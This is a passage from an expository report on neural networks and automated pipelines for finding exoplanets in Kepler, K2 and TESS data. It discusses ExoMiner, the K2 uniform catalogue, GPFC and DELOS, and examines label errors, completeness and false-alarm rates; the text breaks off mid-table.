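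The Warwick models also made mistakes. Nine signals outside Kepler's list of candidates scored above 0.99 and passed the other checks, but all nine were the second dips of eclipsing stars. Kepler's software had already removed the deeper first dips from the light curves, so the measurements no longer showed any sign of a second star. More training on the same measurements would not have corrected the error.

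The team planned to train on simulated signals and adapt the method to TESS, and RAVEN is later work from Warwick.

### ExoMiner and the 301 undecided signals

Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2021) went back to convolutional networks with ExoMiner, but gave it much more information than AstroNet had. Kepler's pipeline produces a one-page summary of graphs and test results for every signal, meant for human experts. The team, based largely at NASA's Ames Research Center, used the contents of that page as ExoMiner's inputs.

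| Input | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whole orbit and close-up of the dip | A shape that suits two stars better than a planet |
| Odd- and even-numbered transits, shown separately | Two stars of unequal brightness, mistaken for one planet with half the true period |
| Close-up of the strongest second dip | A star passing behind another star |
| Movement of the centre of the light during the dip | A source other than the target star |
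| Properties of the star, size of the planet, noise tests | An implausibly large planet, or an instrument fault |

Each graph has its own set of filters, and the design follows the way experts work. For example, to compare the odd and even transits, ExoMiner passes both through the same filters and subtracts one result from the other. It also receives numbers that help experts interpret the graphs, including the transit's depth, which AstroNet never received. Others are the planet's estimated temperature and reflectivity, which help determine the cause of a second dip. A second dip usually means two stars, but a very hot giant planet can also cause one when it passes behind its star and its glow disappears.

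The training and test data came from Kepler's final list and comprised 2,291 planets, 3,538 false positives and 24,779 signals treated as false alarms. The researchers left out unconfirmed candidates to keep the labels as reliable as possible. They also put all signals from the same star in the same set, so the network was never tested on signals from a star it had trained on.

They then compared how many known planets each classifier recovered when 99% of the signals it accepted had to be labelled planets. ExoMiner recovered 93.6% and Warwick's Gaussian process 76.3%. AstroNet, retrained on the same data, recovered 0.1%, because it had given a few false positives some of its highest scores. Most of the designs used filters or similar tools on the folded curve, so ExoMiner's advantage probably comes more from its wider range of inputs than from the network itself.

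ExoMiner misclassified 60 known planets, most of which had failed a single test. The planets of Kepler-444 are an example. The star is so bright that it saturated the detector, which made the measured position of its light unreliable. An expert would ignore the position test, but ExoMiner did not have the star's brightness as an input.

The team then applied ExoMiner to catalogued Kepler signals that were neither confirmed planets nor certified false positives, and validated 301 of them as planets. Kepler's pipeline had already detected all 301, and the mission had published them as objects of interest. ExoMiner could not have found a planet that the pipeline missed, because its inputs come from the report the pipeline produces after a detection.

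*Multiplicity Boost Of Transit Signal Classifiers* (2023) validates 69 more planets by combining ExoMiner's scores with the presence of other candidates around the same star. Planets often come in groups, while false positives are scattered more or less at random among stars, so each candidate is more credible when its star has others.

Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2025) presented the next version, for TESS, in *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler* and applied it to stars that TESS measures every two minutes. Transfer learning means training a network on one set of data and then adapting it to another, which is useful here because astronomers have had many more years to check Kepler's signals. ExoMiner++ is usually credited with about 7,000 TESS candidates, which are signals that the network classed as probable planets, not validated planets. TESS also returns to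 the same stars, so a list of signals can include one planet several times, and the number of separate objects may be much smaller.

*ExoMiner++ 2.0* (2026) extends the method to TESS's full-frame images, which cover the telescope's entire field of view and therefore include many more stars than the two-minute measurements.

### A hybrid network and three "confirmed" planets

*Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning*, a September 2025 paper by Thomas, Bhat and colleagues, has the same main title as Shallue and Vanderburg's. The team re-examined Kepler's undecided signals using a convolutional network with two added components. The first processes the output of the filters as a sequence, forwards and backwards, so that each part of the curve is interpreted in light of the rest. The second, called attention, gives each part of the sequence a weight, which also lets researchers see what influenced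 the score. For real planets, the weights peaked around the transit.

The additions helped somewhat. The hybrid recovered 92.8% of the planets in its test set, compared with 88.7% for a plain convolutional network that the team trained for comparison. The share of accepted signals that were planets was also slightly larger for the hybrid. Its overall accuracy was 95.7%, about the same as AstroNet's published 96.0%.

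According to the abstract, the team started with 1,360 Kepler entries, which the network and further checks reduced to 190 signals. Vespa and other tests validated 13 of these, and the paper describes three as fully confirmed. The score cutoff for the 190 was 0.70, which is reasonable for deciding what to examine next but far too low for validation.

The counts are less consistent. In the introduction, 701 candidates are reduced to 136, and the 13 are described as additional candidates that need follow-up, not as validated planets. In a later passage, 156 of the 190 pass every validation test with a false positive probability below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 13.

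"Fully confirmed" is also misleading. The three planets, KOI-901.01, KOI-1066.01 and KOI-212.01, qualified because they had very strong signals, false positive probabilities close to zero and good prospects for further observation. Thomas and colleagues recommend measuring the mass of KOI-1066.01, which is the step that would normally confirm it, so the three are at most validated. They were not hidden either, since all three were already in the catalogue and had signal-to-noise ratios between 210 and 538, at least 29 times Kepler's threshold.

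### Errors and gaps in the labels

These systems all learn from past classifications of signals, and their developers mostly test them against past classifications too, so a system that repeats an old mistake is scored as correct.

| System | Planets in the labelled data | Other signals | Where the planet labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroNet | 3,600 | 12,137 | Human judgement, including unconfirmed candidates |
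| Warwick 2020 | 2,274 | 6,059 | Confirmed and validated planets |
| ExoMiner | 2,291 | 28,317 | Confirmed and validated planets |
| 2025 hybrid | 3,600 | 12,137 | The same list as AstroNet |

Shallue and Vanderburg checked a small part of their list and found several wrong labels, including two eclipsing binaries, KOI 2950.01 and KOI 5308.01, that were labelled as planets. They assumed that such errors had little effect. The 2025 hybrid used a list with exactly the same totals, so its training data presumably included the same two errors.

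Other errors could affect a whole group of labels. Vespa had validated about half of the known Kepler planets available to Warwick, so a method meant to be independent of vespa had partly learned from its results. Armstrong and colleagues call this reliance on past classifications a weakness. ExoMiner depends on the Robovetter in a similar way. The false alarms in its training data include every signal left off Kepler's list of objects of interest, and for the final catalogue the Robovetter largely decided which signals made the list. If the Robovetter rejected a real planet that nobody later confirmed, ExoMiner learned to reject similar signals, even though such planets are the main targets of a new search of old data.

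Having too few examples of weak signals in the training set may matter as much as having wrong labels. Only 8% of the planets and candidates in AstroNet's training set had a signal-to-noise ratio below 10, and its scores fell steeply for simulated planets below that ratio. Warwick's system and ExoMiner left out unconfirmed candidates, which makes the labels more reliable but probably makes weak signals even scarcer, because small planets with weak signals usually remain candidates.

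Brown dwarfs, which are much heavier than planets but can be about as wide as Jupiter, are another weakness. An earlier team used independent observations to identify 44 planets and three brown dwarfs among Kepler's candidates. Warwick's classifier gave the planets an average planet probability of 0.71 and the brown dwarfs 0.91. ExoMiner's averages were 0.77 and 0.86. Both systems therefore rated the brown dwarfs above real planets on average, though three objects are too few for a firm conclusion and all these averages are below the 0.99 needed for validation.

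ExoMiner's developers tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the labels of a random share of the planets and false positives, retraining the network, and testing it on signals with their original labels. Even with 40% swapped, it still separated planets from other signals well at the usual threshold of 0.5. Scores above 0.99, high enough for validation, disappeared at much lower rates of swapping. About 160 test signals scored that high with no labels swapped, about 30 with 2% swapped, and almost none with 4%. Valizadegan and colleagues argue that a network trained on many wrong labels would not produce the high scores needed for validation.

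This addresses scattered errors well, but is weaker against errors with a common cause. Random label swaps give the network pairs of similar signals, one labelled a planet and the other not, which pulls its scores towards the middle. If vespa or the Robovetter had consistently misclassified one kind of signal, those examples would all have the same wrong label, and the network could repeat the mistake with a score close to 0 or 1.

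The developers tested gaps in the training data in a similar way, by removing false positives. When only 1% of the false positives remained, the share of accepted signals that were real planets barely fell. When none remained, the share was still about 86%, partly because the signals labelled as false alarms included some eclipsing stars. The network can therefore work with few examples of a kind of signal included in its training data. The experiment provides less evidence about kinds that were missing from the start, such as weak signals from small planets on long orbits.

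The Warwick team replied that its models often disagreed with vespa, so they were not simply reproducing its judgements. The Gaussian process also gave a score above 0.99 to KOI-3226.01, which the catalogue listed as a false positive. The researchers found nothing suspicious about the transits in its light curve, although the star's own variations may distort them. They did not validate the signal, but they suggested that its label might need another look. Two signals listed as confirmed planets, KOI-2708.01 and KOI-697.01, ended up with probabilities below 0.01, and the team concluded that both labels were wrong. These two cases provide little evidence about the classifier, because the calculation included evidence that the dips came from other stars, which would have made the result very low almost regardless of the classifier's score. ExoMiner disagreed with the catalogue over Kepler-452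 b, which is listed as confirmed, but the score alone can't settle which is wrong.

Training on simulated signals reduces the need for old labels, because researchers know what each signal represents. Shallue and Vanderburg suggested adding weak simulated planets to AstroNet's training set, and the Warwick team planned to simulate every kind of false positive. The simulations must be realistic, however. Shallue and Vanderburg noted that some of Kepler's simulated eclipsing stars may lack the V-shaped dips that real ones usually have, and a network trained on those would learn the wrong shape.

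## The 172 candidates from Kepler's second mission

The search that found NASA's 172 new K2 candidates vetted its signals with software that applies written tests, as the Robovetter does, rather than with a neural network. Jon Zink led the work as a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, with astronomers from Caltech and elsewhere. Zink, Hardegree-Ullman and colleagues submitted the paper, *Scaling K2. IV. A Uniform Planet Sample for Campaigns 1-8 and 10-18*, in September 2021, and NASA announced the result on 30 November.

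The paper and NASA's announcement both give 747 candidates in all and 18 newly identified multi-planet systems, but they differ on how many candidates were new. The paper gives 366, close to the 372 that Zink (2021) presented in June, and the figure was still 366 when the Astronomical Journal published the paper in December. NASA's announcement gives 172, as does the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *2021 Exoplanet Archive News* (2021), which records adding that many on 3 December. Neither explains the difference.

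A check by eye may account for part of the difference between the 366 new candidates and the archive's 172. In *Scaling K2. V. Statistical Validation of 60 New Exoplanets From K2 Campaigns* (2022), Christiansen, Bhure and colleagues set aside the 273 of the catalogue's 747 signals that were already known planets and looked at the other 474. By subtraction, about 108 of those 474 were candidates that earlier searches had already reported. The team marked 145 of the 474 as likely false positives. Even if all 145 were among the 366 new candidates, 221 would remain, so the archive must have used some other criterion as well.

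### Why K2's light curves contain false dips

After two of Kepler's reaction wheels failed, the pressure of sunlight slowly turned the spacecraft. Engineers reduced the problem by pointing the telescope at fields along the ecliptic, the plane of Earth's orbit, where they could balance the two remaining wheels against the sunlight. The balance was unstable, so the telescope kept rolling slightly out of position and fired its thrusters about every six hours to roll back. It watched each field for about 80 days, a period called a campaign.

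Stars drifted by about one pixel over several hours. Pixels differ in sensitivity, so a star seemed to fade or brighten as its light moved across them. These changes lasted about as long as transits and recurred at regular intervals. For example, a fault that appears at every third thruster firing resembles a planet that orbits every 18 hours. The K2 search found extra signals at that period.

Kepler's original pipeline was not designed for K2 data. People could recognise many of the false dips in the data, so earlier K2 searches relied on people for at least part of the vetting. Those searches found nearly 1,000 candidates but mostly covered the first ten campaigns.

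### From raw light curves to 747 candidates

Zink's team started with 377,163 targets. A program called EVEREST first corrects for the drift by comparing the pixels around each star. A transit dims all of a star's pixels by the same fraction, while drift dims some and brightens others, so the program can estimate the drift's effect and subtract it. In one example, this cut the scatter by three-quarters. The correction can weaken or erase a real transit.

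The next step removes the star's own variations in brightness. The software fits a flexible curve to changes that take more than ten days, then another to changes that take five to ten. It also subtracts strong, regular pulsations with periods under half a day. It leaves in changes that take between half a day and five days, because a curve flexible enough to follow them could remove transits too.

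A search program called TERRA then looks for box-shaped dips that repeat every half a day to about 40 days. A signal needs at least three transits and a signal-to-noise ratio above 8.68, compared with 7.1 for Kepler's original search. The team says it chose the higher threshold arbitrarily to keep the number of signals down.

A spacecraft fault tends to affect many stars at the same moment, so the software counts how many signals have a dip at each half-hour measurement. Campaign 4 had roughly 3,500 measurements. If the counts varied only at random, about one measurement should have had a count more than 3.63 standard deviations from the typical value. Sixteen did, so the software masked those measurements in every light curve and repeated the search.

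Across all the campaigns, this left 140,046 threshold-crossing events. The vetting program, EDI-Vetter, adapts many of the Robovetter's tests and adds some for K2's faults. One compares the scatter during a dip with the scatter outside it, since a planet should not make the measurements noisier. Another rejects likely eclipsing stars unless

(planet radius / star radius) + *b* ≤ 1.04

where *b* is how far from the centre of the star's disc the object crosses, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge. A planet a tenth as wide as its star that crosses halfway to the edge scores 0.6 and passes. A companion half as wide as its star with a *b* of 0.8 scores 1.3 and fails. Light from a neighbouring star can make the companion look smaller, so EDI-Vetter first corrects for any neighbours in the catalogue from Gaia, a European satellite that maps stars.

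Most rejections came from a check on individual transits, similar to the Robovetter's. A signal also fails if one transit supplies most of its strength.

Only 1,046 signals passed every test. Some of the fitting involves random sampling, so a borderline signal can pass once and fail the next time. The team ran each of these signals through the process 50 more times and kept the 806 that passed more than half of the runs. Removing repeat detections from overlapping campaigns left 747 separate candidates.

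### Which steps learn from data

| Step | How it works | Trained on labelled examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for drift | Fits noise patterns in the pixels | No |
| Removing the star's variations | Fits curves to each light curve | No |
| Finding dips | Tries many periods and durations | No |
| Vetting | Applies written tests with fixed limits | No |
| Estimating the star's properties | Uses a random forest, a set of many decision trees | Yes |

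The random forest was trained on stars with detailed spectra and then estimated the size and temperature of other stars from their colours and brightness. Those estimates affect a planet's calculated size but hardly affect whether the pipeline accepts it. The first two steps are also fitted to the data, but only to model the noise in a light curve, and they are not trained on examples of planets.

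Known candidates influenced the vetting rules. Zink, Hardegree-Ullman and colleagues tuned the tests on Campaign 5 in a pilot study, *Scaling K2. II. Assembly of a Fully Automated C5 Planet Candidate Catalog* (2020). Campaign 5 had 246 known candidates, more than any other K2 field. Training also adjusts a neural network to known examples, but here people chose the tests and set the limits, and anyone can read them. NASA described the system as "fully automated" and did not call it AI.

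### Counting the planets that a search missed

Astronomers need to know a search's completeness and reliability to calculate how common planets are. They can measure both with simulated planets and altered light curves, as the Kepler team did. Human vetters would have to judge a very large number of these test signals by the same standard.

Zink's team added simulated transits before the drift correction, so that the test would include any planets erased by that step. For strong signals, the search recovered 74%, and 61% remained after vetting. The fitted curve is

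completeness = 0.609 / (1 + e^(−0.637 × (SNR − 10.85)))

which gives about 12% at the detection limit of 8.68, 57% at an SNR of 15 and 61% at 20. Completeness for strong signals varied from 22% in Campaign 11, towards the crowded centre of the galaxy, to 77% in Campaign 6. It was also lower for planets with exactly three transits, at 48%, than for those with more, at 69%. A planet with only three fails as soon as the vetting discards one of them.

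These figures can turn a detection into an estimate of how many planets exist. Take a planet that orbits a Sun-like star every 30 days and produces a strong signal:

- The chance that its orbit is lined up for transits is about 2.5%.
- The chance that three transits fall within an 80-day campaign is 80/30 − 2, or about 67%.
- The chance that the pipeline finds and accepts it is about 48%.

Multiplying these gives 0.8%, so each such planet in the catalogue represents roughly 130 around the stars searched. If someone had picked the planet out by eye, the 48% and the total would be unknown.

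On upside-down light curves, EDI-Vetter rejected 99.9% of the false alarms but accepted the other 77. In the real data, it rejected about 133 signals for each one it accepted. Together, these results give the catalogue an estimated reliability of 91%, so about 67 of the 747 candidates are probably noise or instrument faults.

Some of the other 680 candidates are probably stars. The team estimated that eclipsing pairs of background stars make up less than 5% of the catalogue. Separately, 28 candidates have calculated radii more than 30 times Earth's, or over two and a half times Jupiter's. Zink and colleagues think these are likely false positives, but kept them because the pipeline is designed not to use estimates of the star's size, which later measurements may revise.

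In Campaign 5, the uniform search recovered only about half of the candidates in its search range that another team had identified with human vetting. It found 75 candidates in that campaign, eight of them new. Most of the new candidates in the full catalogue came from Campaigns 10 to 18, which nobody had searched thoroughly. In Caltech's *Exoplanet Bonanza*, co-author Jessie Christiansen says there was "a lot of unexplored territory" in the data. The large number of new candidates therefore comes more from searching neglected data than from detecting signals that earlier searches had overlooked.

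The catalogue is still useful for population studies because its losses are known. The team's first such study, using Campaign 5 alone, found that planets were about as common there as in Kepler's original field. They may be slightly less common around the Campaign 5 stars, which contain less of the heavier elements, but the difference was too weak to be sure of.

### What has happened to the candidates since

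In the 2022 follow-up study, 329 candidates passed the check by eye, and 91 of them had enough observations to test. Each needed a spectrum, which can reveal a second star, and a sharp image to look for close neighbours. The team also used the validation program vespa and required a false positive probability below 1%.

The last test checked whether the centre of the star's light shifted during transits, which would suggest that a neighbour is causing the dips. The telescope's drift during K2 also moved the light, so most earlier K2 studies omitted this test. Astronomers later had to retract several validated K2 planets because the signals came from eclipsing stars in the same pixel. New software corrects for the drift before comparing positions during and outside transits. Christiansen and colleagues declined to validate a candidate if the probability of a shift at least as large as the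 measured one occurring by chance was below 5%. That rule should also exclude about one real planet in twenty. Their list of validated planets nevertheless includes K2-407 c, for which the probability is 3.7%.

The team validated 60 planets, or 66% of the candidates it tested. The rate for the whole catalogue is probably lower, because the team removed the least convincing signals before testing. At least nine of the 60 first appeared in Zink's catalogue: K2-370 b, K2-390 b, K2-398 b and c, K2-399 b, K2-403 b, K2-405 b, K2-406 b and K2-408 b. The study estimated their masses from their sizes, so in 2022 they were validated rather than strictly confirmed.

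K2-399 b should not count as secure. Its transits only graze the edge of the star, and it scores 1.01 on the test for eclipsing stars, just under the limit of 1.04. Gaia's measurements also fit a single star poorly, with an error score of 5.89, while most other stars in the study score close to 1. Christiansen's team noted the high Gaia score but validated the planet because neither the image nor the spectrum showed a companion.

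The two systems featured in NASA's announcement were still unvalidated. EPIC 249559552 has two candidates, the inner one completing five orbits for every two of the outer one. A sharp image showed a much fainter star 0.4 arcseconds away. If the objects transit that star, they are too large to be planets. EPIC 249731291, with two possible giant planets, still needed a spectrum.

The 31 candidates that failed validation were not all rejected. Some had a nearby star that made the source of the dips uncertain, and others had weak or distorted signals. Another 236 candidates had passed the visual check but lacked the observations needed for a full test.

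The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *K2 Planets and Candidates* (2021) is a continuously updated table that keeps each object listed and changes its status when astronomers confirm it. No published count of how many of the 172 have been confirmed or rejected has been found. The nine planets validated in 2022 were probably among them, but NASA's announcement doesn't list all the candidates, and the number since rejected is unknown.

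## Neural networks that search Kepler's light curves directly

Jian Ge's group at Shanghai Astronomical Observatory has built networks that are used in the search itself, unlike AstroNet and ExoMiner. A program folds each star's light curve at tens of thousands of trial periods, and the network scores every folded curve. The group's first system, GPFC, led to the discovery of five very small planets. Its successor, DELOS, is the subject of the May 2026 paper on Kepler data.

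### Searching by least squares

The group compares its networks with box least squares (BLS), the most widely used method of finding transits. BLS folds a light curve at a trial period and compares it with rectangular dips at many positions and widths. For each combination of position and width, it finds the depth that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the data and the dip.

Suppose six points on a folded curve lie 0, 0, −3, −5, −4 and 0 units from the star's normal brightness. Without a dip, the squared differences add up to 9 + 25 + 16 = 50. A box over the three low points fits best with a depth of 4, which leaves 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the box moves one place to the right, the best depth is 3 and the sum rises to 23. BLS therefore selects the first position, which reduces the original sum by 48.

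The program repeats this at every trial period and checks whether the best one stands out from the rest:

SDE = (highest value − average value) / standard deviation of the values

SDE stands for signal detection efficiency, and the values measure how well a dip fits at each trial period.

Transit least squares (TLS) works like box least squares (BLS) but replaces the box with a realistic transit shape, which has a rounded bottom. It is somewhat more sensitive than BLS but takes much longer to run.

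### GPFC and five planets with orbits under a day

*The GPU Phase Folding and Deep Learning Method for Detecting Exoplanet Transits* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for planets that orbit in less than a day. Finding them requires very precise trial periods. A planet with a 0.65-day orbit goes around its star about 2,250 times in four years, so a one-second error in the trial period makes the transits drift by 37 minutes over that time. The shortest transits of these planets last about 43 minutes. The method, called GPFC, therefore tries 100,000 periods between 0.2 and 1 day, spaced 0.7 seconds apart.

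Folding a light curve that many times is slow on an ordinary processor. A program normally works out how far through the trial period each measurement falls, sorts the measurements into that order and averages them in bins. GPFC skips the sorting, because the order of measurements within a bin doesn't affect their average. It puts them into 4,096 narrow bins and merges these into 256 bins with equal numbers of measurements. This method suits a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once.

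GPFC took about 6 seconds per star, compared with 80 for a standard BLS program. A version of BLS written for graphics processors took 30 seconds, or about one second in a simplified mode. Much of GPFC's speed therefore comes from running on a graphics processor.

The second paper, *Discovery of small ultra-short-period planets orbiting Kepler KG dwarfs* (2023), reports five planets between 0.4 and 0.7 times as wide as Earth, all orbiting stars with other known planets or candidates. Their signal-to-noise ratios are between 6.2 and 7.3, and only one exceeds Kepler's threshold of 7.1. Shanghai Astronomical Observatory's 2024 announcement, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Discover the Closest and Smallest Exoplanets*, credits the discovery to AI and quotes the Princeton astronomer Josh Winn, who had assumed that Kepler's data were "mined out".

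The network may not have been essential, however, because BLS also found all five planets when Wang and colleagues ran it on a graphics processor with the same closely spaced periods. They conclude that Kepler's official search missed the planets because it tried fewer periods.

The evidence that the five are planets is statistical. The team could not rely on the validation program vespa, which gave false positive probabilities anywhere from 0% to 100% when they tested it on simulated transits this weak. They instead used the fact that planets tend to occur in groups, which brought the probability of a false positive below 0.5% for each one. This argument addresses the possibility that eclipsing stars caused the signals, but not the possibility that the signals are noise.

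The team calculated how often a light curve of purely random noise would produce a signal as strong as each of the five planets' signals. The results range from 0.12% to 0.92%, but each is the probability for a single star. The search covered perhaps 3,500 stars, which host 4,716 known planets and candidates. With a limit of 1% per star, noise alone would produce about 35 signals. The team's other tests should remove many of them, but the five planets are less certain than the individual percentages suggest.

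### How DELOS scores a trial period

Liu and colleagues designed DELOS for planets with periods of 100 to 150 days. These transit roughly 10 to 15 times in four years, so folding strengthens their signals much less than for a planet with thousands of transits. The team sees this range as a step towards finding planets with orbits like Earth's.

The number of trial periods depends on how long Kepler observed and how short a transit might be:

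number of periods = 2 × observing time / shortest transit = 2 × 1,460 days / 0.05 days = 58,400

The factor of 2 makes the spacing finer, to avoid missing a signal between two trial periods. Spread evenly, the periods are 74 seconds apart, so a planet's true period is never more than 37 seconds from one of them. Over 14 orbits, that error shifts the transits by less than nine minutes, while the shortest known transits in this range last 72 minutes. The spacing is therefore finer than it needs to be. Liu and colleagues also tested a scheme that needs only 7,567 periods.

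DELOS folds light curves the way GPFC does, but into 4,096 bins instead of 256. For a 150-day orbit, this shortens each bin from 14 hours, which is longer than an Earth twin's whole transit, to less than an hour. Known transits fill between 3 and 23 of these bins. The program then rescales every folded curve to the same noise level so that scores from quiet and noisy stars are comparable.

A convolutional network converts each folded curve into a list of 2,048 numbers. During training, a smaller network shortens this list to a more compact one, *z*. Contrastive learning adjusts both networks so that two curves with transits get similar lists, as do two curves without, while a curve with a transit and one without get different lists. The similarity of two lists, written *z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The penalty for curve *i* is

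*L*ᵢ = −average over *p* of ln [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / *τ*) / sum over *a* of exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₐ / *τ*) ]

Here *p* ranges over the other curves with the same label as *i*, and *a* ranges over all the other curves in the batch. The constant *τ* is 0.07. The total loss is the sum of the penalties for all the curves.

In a small example, one transit curve is compared with just two others, a second transit and a curve of noise. If its similarity to both is 0.9, the fraction in the brackets is a half and the penalty is 0.69. If its similarity to the noise falls to 0.8, the fraction rises to 0.81 and the penalty drops to 0.21. At 0.5, the penalty is only 0.003. Dividing by a small *τ* magnifies slight differences in similarity, so training strongly pushes the network to separate a weak transit from noise that closely resembles it.

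A third network, the classifier, turns the 2,048 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It learns from right and wrong answers, much as AstroNet does, without changing the other two networks. For each star, DELOS produces 58,400 scores, one per trial period, and the highest peak marks the most likely period.

Liu and colleagues trained DELOS on simulated light curves because only a few dozen suitable planets were available. They simulated 100,000 light curves with planets and folded each at the correct period, shifting the transit to 100 different positions. They also folded each at 100 wrong periods to make examples without a visible transit. This produced 20 million folded curves, half with a visible transit.

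DELOS correctly classified 99.3% of the simulated folded curves held back from training. Each star has 58,400 folded curves, so an error rate of 0.7% would produce about 400 mistakes per star. The program therefore accepts a peak only if it stands well above the star's other scores and spans at least five trial periods.

The simulated light curves also contain only random noise, in which each measurement is independent of the others. They don't include the sudden drops and ripples that caused so many false alarms in Kepler's official search.

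### Tests on simulated and known planets

The team compared DELOS with BLS and TLS on another set of simulated light curves, measuring precision and recall, which correspond to reliability and completeness. For signal-to-noise ratios between 6 and 8, DELOS improved the combined precision and recall by 15.5% over BLS and by 11.25% over TLS.

These tests somewhat favoured DELOS, because its training data came from the same simulation method. The team also ranked the BLS and TLS results by SDE, and part of the gain may reflect a weakness of that ranking, since in purely random noise it is hard to do much better than fitting the correct transit shape. The comparison didn't include a similar network trained in the ordinary way, so it doesn't show how much contrastive learning contributed.

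The speed tests depended heavily on the hardware:

| Program | Time per star with 58,400 periods | Time per star with 7,567 periods |
|---|---|---|
| DELOS | 2.3 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| BLS | About 12 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| TLS | About 3 minutes | 51.9 seconds |
| BLS on a graphics processor | 0.7 seconds | Not given |
| TLS on a graphics processor | 18.3 seconds | Not given |

DELOS was 3 to 5 times as fast as ordinary BLS and 74 to 80 times as fast as ordinary TLS. BLS on a graphics processor was about three times as fast as DELOS, but Liu and colleagues report that this version of BLS was less accurate. At 2.3 seconds per star, DELOS could search 156,000 Kepler stars in just over four days.

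The team then tried DELOS on 60 confirmed Kepler planets with periods of 100 to 150 days, and all of them scored above 0.90. TLS performed poorly on a few of these. For example, Kepler-90 f had an SDE of only 7.4 but a DELOS score of 1.00.

This was still a fairly easy test. The paper describes the planets as having low signal-to-noise ratios, but it set the upper limit for the ratio at 150. Only three planets had a ratio below 12: Kepler-1801 c at 8.7, Kepler-1620 b at 10.3 and Kepler-1653 b at 11.9. Half had ratios above 26, and none was in the range from 6 to 8, where DELOS had its largest advantage in the simulations.

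One of the recovered periods is also doubtful. The paper reports that all 60 matched the catalogue to within 0.01%, but it lists Kepler-1185 b at 104.32 days, compared with 104.35 in the catalogue. The difference is about 0.03%, enough to shift the predicted transit times by roughly ten hours over four years.

### How many of the signals are noise?

Next, Liu and colleagues ran DELOS on 3,493 stars with known planets or candidates, after removing every catalogued signal. Most stars scored below 0.70. The paper's several dozen high-scoring signals came from this search, and the team left checking them to a later study.

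To estimate how many high scores noise would produce, the team made two sets of 3,493 light curves without planets. One set contained simulated random noise. For the other, the team removed the known transits from the real light curves and shuffled the data in time, so that any undiscovered transits would no longer repeat regularly.

| Score above | False alarms in simulated noise | False alarms in shuffled Kepler data | Share of shuffled light curves |
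|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 289 | 429 | 12.3% |
| 0.80 | 37 | 189 | 5.4% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 73 | 2.1% |
| 0.95 | Not given | 30 | 0.9% |

The paper shows the scores of the real light curves in a histogram but doesn't state how many exceed 0.90 for comparison. If "several dozen" refers to that threshold, the real data produced no more high scores than the shuffled data, and noise could account for all of them. Two counts of about 73 would typically differ by roughly 12 through chance, so DELOS would need to find nearly 100 signals above 0.90 in the real data to show a clear excess. Some of the signals could still be planets, but the total isn't evidence that any are.

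A stricter threshold removes false alarms but also loses planets. At least seven of the 60 known planets scored below 0.95, including Kepler-1662 b, which had the strongest signal of all.

Even at 0.95, a search of the whole archive would produce a long list of false alarms:

(30 / 3,493) × 156,000 ≈ 1,340

At a threshold of 0.90, the figure is about 3,260. If the archive held another 60 planets that DELOS could find, they would make up only about 4% of the signals scoring above 0.95. Astronomers would need further tests to pick them out, much as the Kepler team needed the Robovetter.

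The true number of false alarms could be higher still. The 3,493 stars all have known planets or candidates, which are easier to find around quiet stars, so the rest of the archive may be noisier. The shuffling may also have removed some of the noise that the test was supposed to include.

Liu and colleagues describe the shuffled data as a test of red noise, in which neighbouring measurements tend to rise and fall together. Red noise from a star's own variations can produce a dip several hours long, with about a dozen consecutive low measurements. Shuffling individual measurements would scatter those low values over four years and remove the dip. Shuffling longer blocks would preserve it, but they don't specify which method they used.

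The shuffled data produced many more false alarms than the simulated noise, but red noise isn't the only possible reason. Shuffling preserves unusually high and low measurements, and each bin averages only 10 to 17 measurements, so one very low value can noticeably lower the average.

In the earlier GPFC work, Wang and colleagues shuffled individual measurements from their five stars. A signal in the shuffled data needed an SDE of 10.24 to 10.68 to reach a false-alarm probability of 1%, close to the 10.69 needed in simulated random noise. They concluded that red noise was not dominant in the original light curves, but the test could not have detected red noise because shuffling would have destroyed it.

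GPFC's results on unshuffled data suggest that red noise matters. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,437 real stars with their known transits removed and found 44 unwanted signals with scores above 0.9, or about 3% of the stars. Ten came from regular pulsations and 32 from slower changes in the star's brightness. GPFC searches much shorter periods than DELOS, so this rate may not apply to DELOS, but shuffling individual measurements would remove nearly all of these signals.

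A better control would shift each three-month block of data by a random amount while keeping the measurements within it in order. This would break up the regular spacing of any planet's transits but preserve dips caused by the star or the instrument. The Kepler team similarly reordered whole years of data. Wang and colleagues used such shifts to check their five planets, but with only ten shifted versions of each light curve.

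*TransitNet* (Yan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Shanghai group, presents a smaller network for the same kind of search and a more systematic way to set its score threshold. The network reached 95.2% accuracy at signal-to-noise ratios of 6 to 8 in tests based on Kepler stars that it had not been trained on.

### Searching for single transits

Other networks search the unfolded light curve, where a single transit can be enough for a detection. Priyanshu (2026) describes ExoVeil, a network trained on 16,499 Kepler light curves to predict a star's brightness. A second program looks for transit-shaped differences between the prediction and the measurements. In tests with simulated single transits, ExoVeil recovered 32% of those 1,000 parts per million deep, about 12 times the depth of Earth's transit across the Sun.

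ExoVeil searched 3,737 Kepler stars and found 179 transit-like signals that are missing from Kepler's final catalogue, 46 of them single transits. The count is above 100, but the paper came out in June 2026, too late to explain the May headlines. The signals are also far from confirmed as planets.

For *Exploring Long-period Architectures*, Matthew Hansen and Jason Dittmann of the University of Florida trained a network to recognise single transits in stretches of Kepler data 128 measurements long, or about 2.6 days. The program moves along the light curve one measurement at a time, so most measurements appear in 128 overlapping stretches. It reports an event where the network detects a transit in more than half of the stretches containing a given measurement.

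Hansen and Dittmann trained one version of their network on brightness alone and another that also received the spacecraft's pointing errors and the speeds of its reaction wheels. They hoped the second version would learn to recognise dips caused by the telescope. Such information had helped in their earlier work, which used stretches of 500 measurements, but this time it made no real difference. Given one stretch with a transit and one without, the brightness-only network gave the transit the higher score 81% of the time, and the other network did so 80% of the time. They suggest that the spacecraft's disturbances may last too long to be captured in the shorter stretches used this time.

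They ran both networks on 1,605 systems with known planets or candidates. Most of the remaining work was vetting, much of it by eye. The brightness-only network's results shrank as follows:

| Stage | Events left |
|---|---|
| Detected by the network, excluding known planets | 3,615 |
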